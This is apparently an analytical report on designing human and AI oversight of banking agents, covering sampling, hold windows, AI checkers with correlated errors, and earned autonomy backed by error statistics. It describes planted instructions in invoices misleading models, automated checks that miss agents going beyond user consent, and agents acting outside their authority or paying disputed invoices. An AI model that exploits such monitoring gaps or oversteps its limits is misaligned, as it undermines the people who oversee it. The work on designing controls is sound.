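Review after execution is enough when the bank can tolerate the errors that will happen before it notices. With a 2% sample, the bank can estimate their total harm by multiplying the harm from one error by about 150. For £20 fee refunds, the total is at most £3,000, which is a good reason not to approve them one by one. For £48,000 supplier payments that are 80% recoverable, the loss is £1.4 million. For loan rejections, 150 people would be refused a loan by mistake, and the bank would have to reach them before they gave up on a house or a business. The calculation applies only to errors that repeat. If a single error would do unacceptable harm, somebody has to approve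 the action first.

### Hold windows

A hold window is a set delay before an action takes effect, during which someone can cancel it. If nobody responds, an action in a hold window goes ahead, while an action that needs approval waits indefinitely. If the only reviewer is ill, an approval requirement therefore creates a backlog, and a hold window lets errors through unreviewed.

A hold on its own helps only if somebody has a reason to check the held transaction. A customer who receives a message about a transfer she did not request may object within the hour, but a supplier will not complain about a duplicate payment it has not yet received.

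Holds are more useful when combined with sampling. If the bank samples payments when the agent proposes them instead of after they leave, reviewers can spend the same ten hours and find a fault while the money is still in the bank. With a three-day hold and a plain 2% sample, the bank has a 95% chance of seeing an error from a new fault before the first wrong payment goes out. It can then freeze all payments still on hold and check similar ones. With the risk-weighted sample, a one-day hold gives a 99% chance, provided the errors are where the bank expects them.

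The policy engine should release the day's payments only after staff have recorded that they finished reviewing the sample. If the hold simply expires on schedule, payments will go out unreviewed in weeks when staff have no time to check them.

A delay is unacceptable for a card payment in a shop, and it would defeat the purpose of a fraud block. Some errors also become visible only once money has moved. Citibank noticed its Revlon mistake the next day, but a one-day hold on the principal might not have helped. If staff noticed because $894 million had gone, a hold would only have postponed the discovery.

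### What human oversight costs

Pan's figure for human oversight comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which estimates that oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Most of the rest is spent on tokens, the units in which companies buy a language model's work. The percentage excludes fixed running costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey bases the estimate on its own analysis and client work and doesn't state how many banks it covers, so it is a rough guide to one kind of agent.

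Human review can be expensive even when it covers only a minority of cases. McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10% to 20% of a customer onboarding agent's runs, but does not say whether they would do so before or after the account opens. If reviewers checked 15% of an agent's runs and accounted for 70% of its variable costs, reviewing every run would make those costs about five times as high. Halving the share they review would cut variable costs by 35%, about three times the saving from halving the price of tokens.

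Oversight's large share of the running costs gives banks a strong motive to move from approval to sampling, but it doesn't show that oversight is too expensive. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, five to seven agents work under two to four teams of people, and the total cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30. McKinsey advises redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler.

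### When to insist on prior approval

Prior approval is the only one of these arrangements in which a person reviews a particular action before it can do harm. That is reason enough to require it for a £250,000 instant payment or a change to a supplier's account number, where the loss may be permanent even if the bank finds the mistake in a sample three days later.

The argument that prior approval establishes responsibility is weaker than it sounds, because a manager who spent six seconds on a payment has accepted the blame for it without judging it. Approval does attach a name to each decision, which auditors and courts find useful, and Pan argues that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. In its draft, the FSB asks firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, and the FCA wants oversight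 that is more than box-ticking.

Sampling makes better use of limited attention. Ten hours a day is enough for either 200 reviews of three minutes each or 10,000 approvals of less than four seconds each. Reviewers may also have more evidence, because after an action is complete, a second payment for the same invoice may have appeared or the customer may have complained. However, nobody is waiting for a review, so a reviewer who falls a week behind may hear nothing while another 250 errors take effect, whereas suppliers call when approvals are late.

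Under sampling, the manager who decided that the actions could go ahead without approval is responsible. She should sign a record of the share of actions that staff will review and the loss the bank expects before anyone detects a fault, which is £59,000 in the example above. If she won't sign for that figure, the bank should review a larger share, add a hold window or require approval.

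## Whether an AI system can be the checker

A 2% sample leaves 9,800 of the larger bank's 10,000 daily actions unread. A second AI system could read all of them before they take effect, so banks will want to know whether it can replace the human checker. The rules may not accept a checker that isn't a person, however many errors it catches, and a system they do accept may still miss the agent's errors, so a bank has to settle both points.

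### Who the rules accept as a checker

Some rules require the checker to be a particular kind of person. FINRA, the body that oversees US broker-dealers, requires each firm to have a registered principal review its securities transactions. A principal is a supervisor who has registered with FINRA, usually after passing an exam, so software cannot be one. However, FINRA's Rule 3110 lets a firm use a risk-based system to decide which transactions need detailed review, and software can make that selection. Rule 2210 is stricter. It requires a principal to approve most advertisements and other material for retail customers before the firm uses them, so an AI system can suggest changes but cannot give the approval.

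Germany's lending rule instead assigns the votes on a loan to parts of the bank. BaFin, the financial supervisor, sets minimum requirements for risk management, known as MaRisk. The 2024 version requires two votes in favour of a loan, one from the front office, which deals with the customer, and one from the back office, which must be separate from the front office up to the management board. If the votes conflict, the bank must refuse the loan or send it to a higher level of authority. A bank may require only one vote for loans it classes as low-risk.

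Because MaRisk gives the votes to divisions, it seems to leave more room for software than FINRA's rules do. The back office could have an AI system analyse the borrower's accounts and draft the vote, but someone in the division would still need the authority to cast it and would answer to the board member in charge. A greater worry is that both divisions might use the same model, so their two votes would reflect a single judgment.

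MaRisk places responsibility for developing and monitoring a bank's credit-rating methods outside the front office, so that the people who want to make loans don't control how those loans are rated. A bank could apply the same principle to payments by barring the team that runs the maker from configuring the checker.

The exemption for low-risk loans also weakens the case for automating the second vote, because an AI checker would save the most work on small, standard loans, which a bank can often approve with one vote already.

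Neither rule covers a bank's payments to its own suppliers. The nearest US equivalent is the FDIC's expectation that two or more individuals complete a transaction, which, read literally, excludes an AI system as either maker or checker.

### What regulators have said since 2025

Regulators have grown more doubtful that people can approve everything an agent does. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a central-banking forum, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) doubted that firms could realistically keep a person involved in everything their agents do. She suggested that finance may need more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability, but did not propose AI checkers. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports a similar view among executives at the Bank and the FSB, who suggested that keeping overall accountability matters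 more than having a person involved in everything.

At three roundtables with the Bank of England in late 2025, several participants from banks and insurers wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around what AI systems do, because nobody can trace how a complex model turns inputs into outputs (Bank of England, 2026).

The FSB's June draft came closest to recommending that AI systems monitor other AI systems. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB expects such monitoring to become warranted as agents multiply. The monitoring system would alert people when an agent drifts outside its set limits, and institutions and individuals would remain accountable. The article also says that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found some of its members experimenting with AI systems that assess other AI systems. IOSCO's report is a toolkit for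 supervisors, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes as non-binding and non-prescriptive.

In the United States, FINRA wants firms that use generative AI to log prompts and outputs, track model versions and have people regularly check for errors and bias, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. FINRA lists acting without human sign-off and exceeding their authority among the risks of agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

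An AI system that alerts people does a very different job from one that approves payments. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB, makes this distinction. A monitoring system judges whether an agent is behaving normally, but somebody still has to decide what authorizes a particular action. GOLDAi wants that decision to come from rules the institution governs, or from a person with delegated authority, the relevant evidence and enough time. The company sells this kind of control and its founder has a patent pending on such a system, so it has a commercial interest, but the distinction doesn't depend on its product.

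Few firms have given AI agents this authority so far. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings come from 105 firms and do not describe the whole sector.

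### When maker and checker are wrong together

Suppose the maker gets 2% of payments wrong and the checker misjudges 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% × 5%, or 0.1%, of payments. A bank that processes 3,000 payments a day would send out about three bad ones.

The maker's and checker's errors are independent only if a mistake by the maker on a payment doesn't change the probability that the checker is wrong about it too. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 when they are independent. If the maker's error rate is *p* and the checker's is *q*, both are wrong on a share of payments equal to *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). With error rates of 2% for the maker and 5% for the checker, that share is 0.1% if the errors are independent and about 1% if ρ is 0.3.

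| Correlation between errors | Payments on which both are wrong | Maker's errors the checker misses | Bad payments sent, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 20% | 12 |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 51% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 81% | 49 |

The checker judges 95% of payments correctly in every row. A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy for a checker that misses half of the maker's errors. A human checker who missed 30% of those errors, for reasons unrelated to why the maker made them, would do better, letting 18 bad payments through.

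The two systems can make errors on the same payments even if they don't resemble each other, because some payments are harder than others. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 invoices are difficult, perhaps because they are poor scans or contain credit notes, and neither system errs on the rest. The maker gets 60 of the difficult ones wrong, and the checker misjudges 150. Even if the two fail independently within this group, the checker will misjudge half of the maker's 60 errors, or 30, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between their errors across all 3,000 invoices.

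In the example, 120 of the checker's 150 errors were false alarms, meaning good payments that it refused. The other 30 were bad payments that it approved.

A bank can measure the overlap by running both systems on past invoices with known correct answers and counting how many of the maker's errors the checker misses. Among 3,000 invoices, the maker should get about 60 wrong. If the checker misses 30 of those, its true miss rate on the maker's errors is probably between 37% and 63%, which is precise enough to rule out the two systems making errors independently. Planted errors are less useful because an employee who invents them has no reason to choose the ones the maker tends to make.

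### Evidence that models share errors

Separately built software systems can fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were individually reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

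Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors, and the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed.

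*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, supports this. It introduces a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, adjusted for each model's accuracy. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable.

If that trend holds, better models will help less than a bank might expect. Suppose an upgrade halves both error rates, to 1% and 2.5%, while the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Bad payments that get past both systems would fall only from 30 a day to 24. Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, and exam questions differ from invoices, so the correlation at a particular bank could be much higher or lower.

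Given the 60% figure, a bank could use a second model without asking it for approval. The second model reads the invoice without seeing the first model's answer, and ordinary software compares the two amounts. An error gets through only if both models produce the same wrong amount. In the example, if 60% of the 30 shared errors were identical, 18 would get through and the software would hold the other 12. Data-entry departments have long done the same with two typists. The gain could be smaller with invoices, because a scan that hides the decimal point tends to mislead both models in the same way.

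### Models that judge their own work

Having the maker check its own work is cheaper, but the evidence for it is worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 200 school mathematics problems, then told it to review its answers without any outside information. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones reason at greater length before answering.

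*Self-Correction Bench* (Ken Tsui, 2025) tested 14 models on identical errors placed either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. The models often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own output. Tsui measured this "blind spot" at 64.5% on average. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models mostly had the knowledge they needed to correct it.

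This is a reason for a bank to give the checker a separate session, in which the maker's payment is presented as someone else's work. A second copy of the same model would then avoid this blind spot, but it would still misread the same scans and misunderstand the same clauses because it learned from the same data.

Programmers who let agents work unattended have reached a similar rule. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) ranks fixed tests first among ways of verifying an agent's work, followed by written rules, results in real use, and a model acting as judge. Human approval comes last because he counts it as supervision, not as an automated check. Where a model has to judge, he recommends a different one, "never the same agent approving itself".

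Macedo also classified 50 published recipes for running coding agents. Half relied mainly on fixed tests, a fifth on rules, and 22% on a model as judge. These shares reflect the designers' preferences and don't measure how many errors each method catches. Code is also easier to check than some bank actions, because a program either passes its test or fails it. A bank can compare an invoice amount with the purchase order, but it has no such test for a forged request to change an account number.

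### Four possible checkers

A bank's checker could be a policy engine, a second copy of the maker's model, a different model that works from different data, or an employee with help from an AI system. The table compares how each would probably handle five problems with a supplier payment. Its entries are inferences from how each checker works, not test results.

| Problem | Policy engine | Second copy of the model | Different model, using the bank's own records | Employee assisted by AI |
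|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount exceeds the order | Always holds it | Usually notices | Usually notices | Usually notices |
| Maker misread a poor scan | Holds it if the order shows a different amount | Often misreads it too | May notice an unusual amount | Notices if she opens the invoice |
| Invoice contains a planted instruction | Unaffected, since it doesn't interpret the text | Exposed to it | Not exposed | Exposed only through the AI system's summary |
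| Forged request changed the account number | Holds it until somebody records a call | Sees a matching account | Sees a new account but can't tell whether it is genuine | Can call the supplier |
| Supplier never did the work | Holds it if there is no service record | Sees a valid invoice | May notice an odd pattern | Can ask the branch |

The policy engine is the most reliable checker for anything a rule can express. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, which brings together financial firms, technology companies and academics, discussed placing "execution boundaries" between a model's reasoning and the fixed software that acts on it. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (June 2026) report that members considered the technical means for such guardrails increasingly well established. However, the engine can check an action only against its rules and records, so it will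 pass a false invoice that satisfies both.

A second copy of the maker's model is the least useful checker. It may catch the maker's random errors, but it is unlikely to catch a misunderstanding. KPMG's warning about agents that share a model applies here.

Using a different model for the checker helps, but much of the benefit comes from giving it different data. Two models from rival companies that read the same forged letter will both find it plausible. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members suggested in February that agents' shared dependencies and shared points of attack could lead to related failures "even where the underlying AI models differ". These are the members' views, not the Bank's. A checker that takes the order from the purchasing system, the account number from the supplier record and the last two years of payments from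 the ledger has a real chance of noticing what the maker could not.

A bank that buys its payment agent and its checking software from two vendors may find that both run on the same model. In the Bank and FCA survey, the three largest providers accounted for 54% of firms' reported relationships with companies that supply models over the internet. Vendors can also change models at short notice, so a bank should require different models in its contracts and measure the overlap in errors again after either system changes.

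An employee with an AI assistant is the strongest of the four against forgery, because she can contact people outside the bank's systems. Her results depend on how the bank divides the work with the system. If the system checks all 3,000 payments and sends her team only the 150 it flags, four checkers have more than 11 minutes for each. They can clear the 120 good payments and stop the 30 bad ones, but they never see the 30 bad payments the system missed. If the system instead recommends approval or refusal on every payment, the team sees all 60 bad payments, but it has only 34 seconds for each payment, and the recommendation is wrong on half of the bad ones.

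### The case for AI checkers and the replies to it

The best argument for an AI checker is that it reads the last invoice of the day as carefully as the first, whereas people who approve hundreds of requests become less careful. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automated check also blocked far more of the planted commands than human testers did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so the result does not show how often the check misses the agent's own mistakes.

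An AI checker with steady attention also repeats its mistakes. A model that misses a currency conversion error in one dollar invoice is likely to approve every invoice with the same error until someone corrects it.

An AI checker can also cover every payment, and as with the expense reports, this may matter more than accuracy. If it caught only half of the larger bank's 50 daily errors, it would still find 25, while checking a 2% sample would find about one. Unlike sampling, it would also hold good payments, about 400 a day at the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, and somebody would have to clear them.

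Critics respond that full coverage may spread the same blind spot across many banks. In June, members of the consortium warned of errors that spread slowly through firms and become visible only when someone compares firms. If several banks buy the same checker, a forged invoice that gets past it at one bank will probably get past it at the others. The FCA intends its incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses, which should help if banks report the errors their checkers missed as well as those they caught.

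Planted instructions are a harder problem because wording that misleads the maker may also mislead a checker that reads the same invoice. The usual solution is to withhold the invoice's text from the checker, but then the checker cannot notice that the maker misread it. A bank can resolve this by dividing the work as in invoice matching, so that the model only copies out the figures and a policy engine compares them with the order. If the model obeys a planted instruction, the worst it can do is return a false figure, and the engine holds the payment unless that figure matches the order.

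The last objection is that no one is accountable for an AI system's decision. Supporters of AI checkers reply that the manager who put the system into service is accountable for it, as she would be for a fixed rule. This is compatible with the FCA's expectation that firms hold senior managers personally responsible for their AI systems. But the reply works only if the manager knows what risk she is accepting. She can read a fixed rule, but for an AI checker she needs the measured share of the maker's errors that it misses for each type of payment, and the loss the bank should expect as a result.

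### Allowing the checker to refuse

A bank can get much of the benefit of an AI checker by letting it hold payments but not release those that need an employee's approval. If the checker then misses a bad payment, the bank is no worse off than it would be without the checker, provided employees don't review payments less carefully because the AI is also checking them.

An AI checker suits the actions that bypass prior approval, because even one that would be a poor substitute for an employee is much better than no checker. Of the smaller bank's 3,000 daily actions, 2,500 fall into the two lowest tiers. If all of them were £2,000 payments with a 2% error rate, 50 would be wrong, and a checker that misses half would stop 25. If each uncaught error costs £400, the checker would save £10,000 a day. Employees would have to review those 25 payments and about 100 correct ones held by mistake, which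 at three minutes each would take about six hours and cost £250.

Suppose a £250,000 instant payment now needs two employees, and the bank replaces the second with an AI checker that misses half of the agent's errors. This would save £2 of staff time. A second employee who caught 70% of the errors left by the first would prevent an average loss of £249, while the AI checker would prevent about £178 if it caught half of them. The bank would therefore lose about £71 more per payment, on average, to save £2. It could justify the change only by showing that, on payments of this kind, the AI checker catches more of the errors the first employee misses than a second employee does.

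## Relaxing human approval as an agent's record grows

An AI checker that can only hold payments leaves employees with as many approvals as before. To reduce that number, a bank has to let the agent do more without their approval. The usual proposal is earned autonomy, which means relaxing human approval as an agent builds a record of correct actions.

Banks already relax approval requirements for employees in a similar way. A bank might let a new loan officer approve loans of up to £25,000 herself and send anything larger to a senior colleague or a committee. If few of her loans go bad over the next two or three years, the bank raises her limit to £100,000.

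An agent builds a record much faster than a person does. A loan officer might decide 200 loans a year, while an agent might prepare 400 supplier payments a day.

The comparison is misleading in other respects. The officer stays the same person, but a vendor may replace the agent's model. A bad loan comes to light when the borrower stops paying, but a supplier that receives the same payment twice may keep quiet. An experienced officer usually understands what an instruction is for, whereas the FSB's final report warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", according to CNA. For example, an agent told to clear the overdue invoices might pay the ones the bank is disputing.

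A bank also has less reason to raise an agent's limit than an officer's. It raises an officer's limit partly to reward her and keep her from leaving, and neither reason applies to an agent.

### Four stages

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify and measure agents, separates an agent's capability (how well it performs on tests) from its autonomy (how much it does without its user). The bank sets the agent's autonomy, so even a very capable agent can stay under full approval while the bank gathers evidence.

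The scheme below is an illustration for the agent that prepares 400 supplier payments a day.

| Stage | What the agent does | What employees do | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running | Prepares payments that the bank never sends | Prepare and approve the same payments as usual | A full month in which staff explain every difference, plus a set of difficult old invoices |
| 2. Full approval | Enters real payments | Approve each one | A clean record long enough for that size of payment |
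| 3. Approval of exceptions | Sends payments that pass every fixed rule | Approve the rest, and review 10% of those sent | The same standard, applied separately to the exceptions |
| 4. Sampling | Resolves most exceptions too | Review a sample afterwards | None, but the authority expires unless somebody renews it |

During shadow running, clerks should not see the agent's version of a payment before they finish their own, or they may copy it. When the two versions differ, someone has to check the documents, because the clerk may be wrong. The trial should last at least a month so that it includes month-end and some unusual invoices. Managers will be tempted to cut it short because it saves no work while the bank pays for both the agent and the clerks.

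The FSB's draft suggests a similar first step, limiting an agent's access to outside systems until the firm is confident that the agent can use them safely. One of its case studies describes a large international bank that postponed a new machine-learning model for its trading business after a trial and kept the simpler model already in use. The new model did not consistently perform better, and its training data differed from the data it would meet in practice. The case involved a trading model, not an agent, but a bank that has never had an agent fail shadow running should consider whether its test is too easy.

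The tiers still set a ceiling. However good the agent's record, a change to a supplier's account number stays at stage 2.

### How long a clean record has to be

A bank can estimate an upper limit on an agent's error rate with the formula auditors use for a sample without errors. When the error rate *p* is small, the chance of *n* payments without an error is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* reaches about 3. After *n* payments without an error, the bank can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 payments without an error, and showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000. If staff find one error, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 47,000 payments.

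How low the agent's error rate must be before human approval can be relaxed depends on what a mistake costs. Under the earlier assumptions, a review costs £2 and catches 70% of errors. It costs more than it saves when the error rate falls below £2 divided by 70% of the money the bank could not recover from a mistake. The table converts that rate into a number of error-free payments.

| Payment | Error rate at which a review stops being worthwhile | Clean payments needed | If reviewers catch only 70% of errors |
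|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000, 80% recoverable | 0.71% | 420 | 600 |
| £48,000, 80% recoverable | 0.03% | 10,000 | 14,400 |
| £250,000, 5% recoverable | 0.0012% | 250,000 | 356,000 |

An agent could meet the first row's requirement in a couple of days, but the bank should wait until the agent has handled a full month's variety of invoices. The second row takes two years if the bank makes 20 payments a day of about £48,000 each. No ordinary bank will reach the third row. A record can therefore justify less approval for small, frequent payments, but not for the large ones that worry managers most.

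A bank that keeps a single record for all of an agent's payments could miss how little evidence it has about the large ones. If an agent has made 30,000 payments of £200 and 30 of £250,000, all correct, the 95% upper bound on its overall error rate is 0.01%. For the 30 large payments alone, the bound is 9.5%, or almost three wrong payments out of 30. Three wrong payments would put £600 at risk at the smaller size and £750,000 at the larger. If the bank makes 30 large payments a year, it would need a thousand years without an error to show that their error rate is at most 0.01%.

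The 3/*n* rule also assumes that each payment is a separate test, but an agent tends to repeat its mistakes on the same invoice layout. If the 30,000 payments went to 200 suppliers, each using one layout, the agent has effectively passed 200 tests about 150 times each. The upper bound on the share of layouts it misreads is then about 1.5%, and this is the relevant bound when the bank takes on a new supplier.

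Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of getting through any particular 3,000 payments without an error. But if it makes 100,000 payments a year, enough for 33 such runs, the chance that at least one is clean is about 82%. A bank that restarts the count after each error and promotes the agent after its first clean run will almost always promote it eventually. The bank should instead count every error since the agent last changed.

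### Whether anybody would have noticed an error

A record with no detected errors is useful only if checkers would have caught errors. If they catch 70% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after *n* clean payments rises from 3/*n* to 4.3/*n*. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the bound is 22/*n*, so 30,000 clean payments show only that the error rate is below about 0.07%. If checkers approve everything without looking, even a long record provides no evidence of the error rate. The bank therefore needs to measure the catch rate with planted errors before it can use approvals as evidence.

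*Hedwig* (2026), a research tool for supervising coding agents, learns from a user's past decisions how often to check in. In its evaluation, a made-up user who had approved 95% of requests got fewer check-ins and no longer had to approve low-risk plans before work began. At a bank, such a rule would give the most freedom to the agent whose checker was rubber-stamping, because it treats approval as evidence that the work was correct. *Hedwig* also has a safeguard worth copying. It requires approval for changes to security-sensitive files, whatever the user's habits.

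Some errors take time to appear. A supplier that receives too little will complain within a few weeks, and a forged invoice may come to light when the real supplier asks for its money. Once the agent sends payments without approval, the bank should not count a payment as correct until such errors have had time to appear, unless an employee has checked it against the documents.

### When the count starts again

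An agent's past record no longer reliably predicts its errors after it gets a new model version, a new tool or a new type of work. If the bank lets an agent that prepares payments also email suppliers, the agent could disclose confidential information, and its record of correct payments doesn't show how likely that is. Similarly, an agent that has handled only invoices has no record on customer refunds.

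Software that checks permission can wrongly apply an old approval to a new action. Anthropic tested the automated check in Claude Code on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A bank should expect its managers to make the same mistake, so it should write down exactly which work an agent's record covers.

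Resetting an agent's record whenever its model changes limits how much autonomy the agent can earn. If the vendor replaces the model every quarter, an agent that makes 400 payments a day completes about 25,000 before each reset. Even if it makes no mistakes, it cannot reach the 30,000 payments needed to show an error rate below 0.01%.

A full reset is also expensive, because approving all 400 daily payments takes 20 hours of staff time, or £800 a day. The bank can reduce the cost by first running the new version on old invoices. It can then give the new version 40 live payments a day, all with approval, while the old version handles the rest. This takes two hours of review a day, and the new version would reach 420 clean payments in 11 working days. The bank can do this only if its vendor lets both versions run at once.

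Poor results should also return an agent to closer human oversight. The FSB's draft recommends that firms define triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based on performance metrics or users' requests. It gives the example of an agent that hands cases to people when its accuracy falls below a set standard. It also favors thresholds that firms set before they see the results, since a manager who sets them afterwards can find reasons to discount the errors. The table lists suggested triggers for a bank.

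| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The model, prompt or tools change | Old invoices first, then full approval; the count starts again |
| A new type of payment or document arrives | Shadow running for that work only |
| The agent tries to act outside its authority | The bank cuts off its access and investigates |
| Errors push the upper bound above the limit for that size of payment | Back one stage |
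| The policy engine refuses three proposals in a row | An employee reviews the agent's recent work before it continues |
| Reviewers fall behind, or miss too many planted errors | The agent cannot move up, and new payments don't count towards its record |

Claude Code has a trigger like the fifth one. After the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to step in.

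Tightening human approval for an agent should take much less evidence than relaxing it. Ten working days of unnecessary full approval would cost the bank £8,000, while one wrong £48,000 payment would cost it £9,600 even if it recovered 80% of the money.

### How programmers extend trust

The best measurements of how people relax their supervision come from programming. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users had completed roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users.

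Anthropic's interpretation is that new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users supervise as well as before. Users who approve every step can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they might interrupt more once they no longer approve each step, even if they pay no more attention. Experienced users still let more than 90% of turns pass without interrupting. People who had a bad experience with the agent may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

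*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real coding sessions, suggests that users make many of their corrections afterwards. They interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts, once the turn had finished. Correcting work afterwards suits programmers, who can usually restore the previous version of a file. Anthropic used its own model to assess about a million agent actions by its business customers and other developers, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of those actions and finance for a few percent at most, so the figure is a poor guide to banking. Relying on later correction would be dangerous in a department that sends instant payments.

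A bank also shouldn't rely on the agent to stop and ask when it is unsure. Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* found that across all kinds of tasks, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Both findings can be true, but neither shows that the agent asked at the right moments.

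Model releases seem to have made little difference to users' trust. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and that they grew smoothly across new releases. Anthropic suggests that users were building trust in the product, among other possible reasons. If so, they carried that trust from one model to the next, whereas a bank should build it again for each new model.

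Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the agent improved during those months, and staff probably got better at using it, so the figures don't show how many mistakes staff would have caught by intervening as often as before.

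These users relaxed their approvals as they became familiar with the tool, and Claude Code did not require them to measure its error rate first. Bank employees would probably do the same without written tests. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, based on October 2026 interviews with executives at Paymentology, Tungsten Automation, Maverick Payments and i2c, reports agreement that software's authority should depend on evidence and that employees should assess its performance before widening its permissions. These companies sell payment services or software, so they benefit when banks automate. JPMorganChase also supported the FSB's draft in its response, but a bank can support a menu of practices without committing to any particular test.

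### Cost pressure and wasted attention

Critics of earned autonomy argue that the agent's authority will grow whether or not its record justifies it, because the savings are immediate and easy to measure, while the losses come later and may appear in another department's budget. Moving the 400 daily payments from full approval to a 2% sample, for example, would cut review time from 20 hours a day to 24 minutes and save about £196,000 a year.

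Sampling saves money only if the error rate is low enough. Suppose every payment is for £2,000 and the bank recovers 80% of each mistaken one. If 0.1% of payments are wrong, full approval would prevent about £28,000 of losses a year, so sampling is clearly cheaper. If 1% are wrong, full approval would prevent about £280,000, and sampling costs the bank more than it saves. A manager under pressure to cut costs has an incentive to assume the lower rate.

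Staffing makes the change hard to reverse. Full approval of 400 payments a day takes three checkers. A year after the bank moves to sampling, they will have other jobs, and when a trigger sends the agent back to stage 2, there will be too few checkers to approve every payment. The bank should then reduce the agent's volume to what its remaining staff can handle. One checker can carefully review 140 payments in a seven-hour day, so the other 260 have to wait or go to clerks. If the bank isn't willing to accept that delay, its triggers will not work in practice.

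Keeping full approval forever also has drawbacks. Employees who spend three minutes on each of 30,000 small payments use up 1,500 hours, and their attention declines as they work. According to The Asian Banker, the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB draft's recommendations on oversight. The Decoder reports that Anthropic opposes rules requiring approval of every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells the agent, but its users' high acceptance rates suggest that much of that approval is routine.

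The case for relaxing approval is stronger for small payments to verified suppliers, because the evidence accumulates within weeks, mistakes lose little money, and the time saved can go to riskier work. Critics are right about payments of £250,000, since no realistic record could justify removing the approver, and keeping one costs the bank £2 a payment. Payments between these extremes are harder to decide. A bank might collect 4,000 clean payments of £48,000 and decide that this is close enough to 10,000. It should move to checking only a sample of payments if somebody outside the payments team formally accepts the shortfall in evidence. With 4,000 clean payments, the error rate could still be 0.075%, which at 20 payments a day would mean a loss of up to about £36,000 a year.

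The bank can also make the agent's permission to work at stage 3 or 4 expire, for example every three months, so that the agent returns to full approval unless somebody renews it. The person who renews it should not have built the agent. The FSB's draft similarly suggests that staff who did not help design or develop an AI system should monitor it after deployment. Renewal could become a formality, so the form should require the number of errors found, the number of payments reviewed, the catch rate on planted errors and the date of the last model change. If any of these is missing, the permission should lapse.
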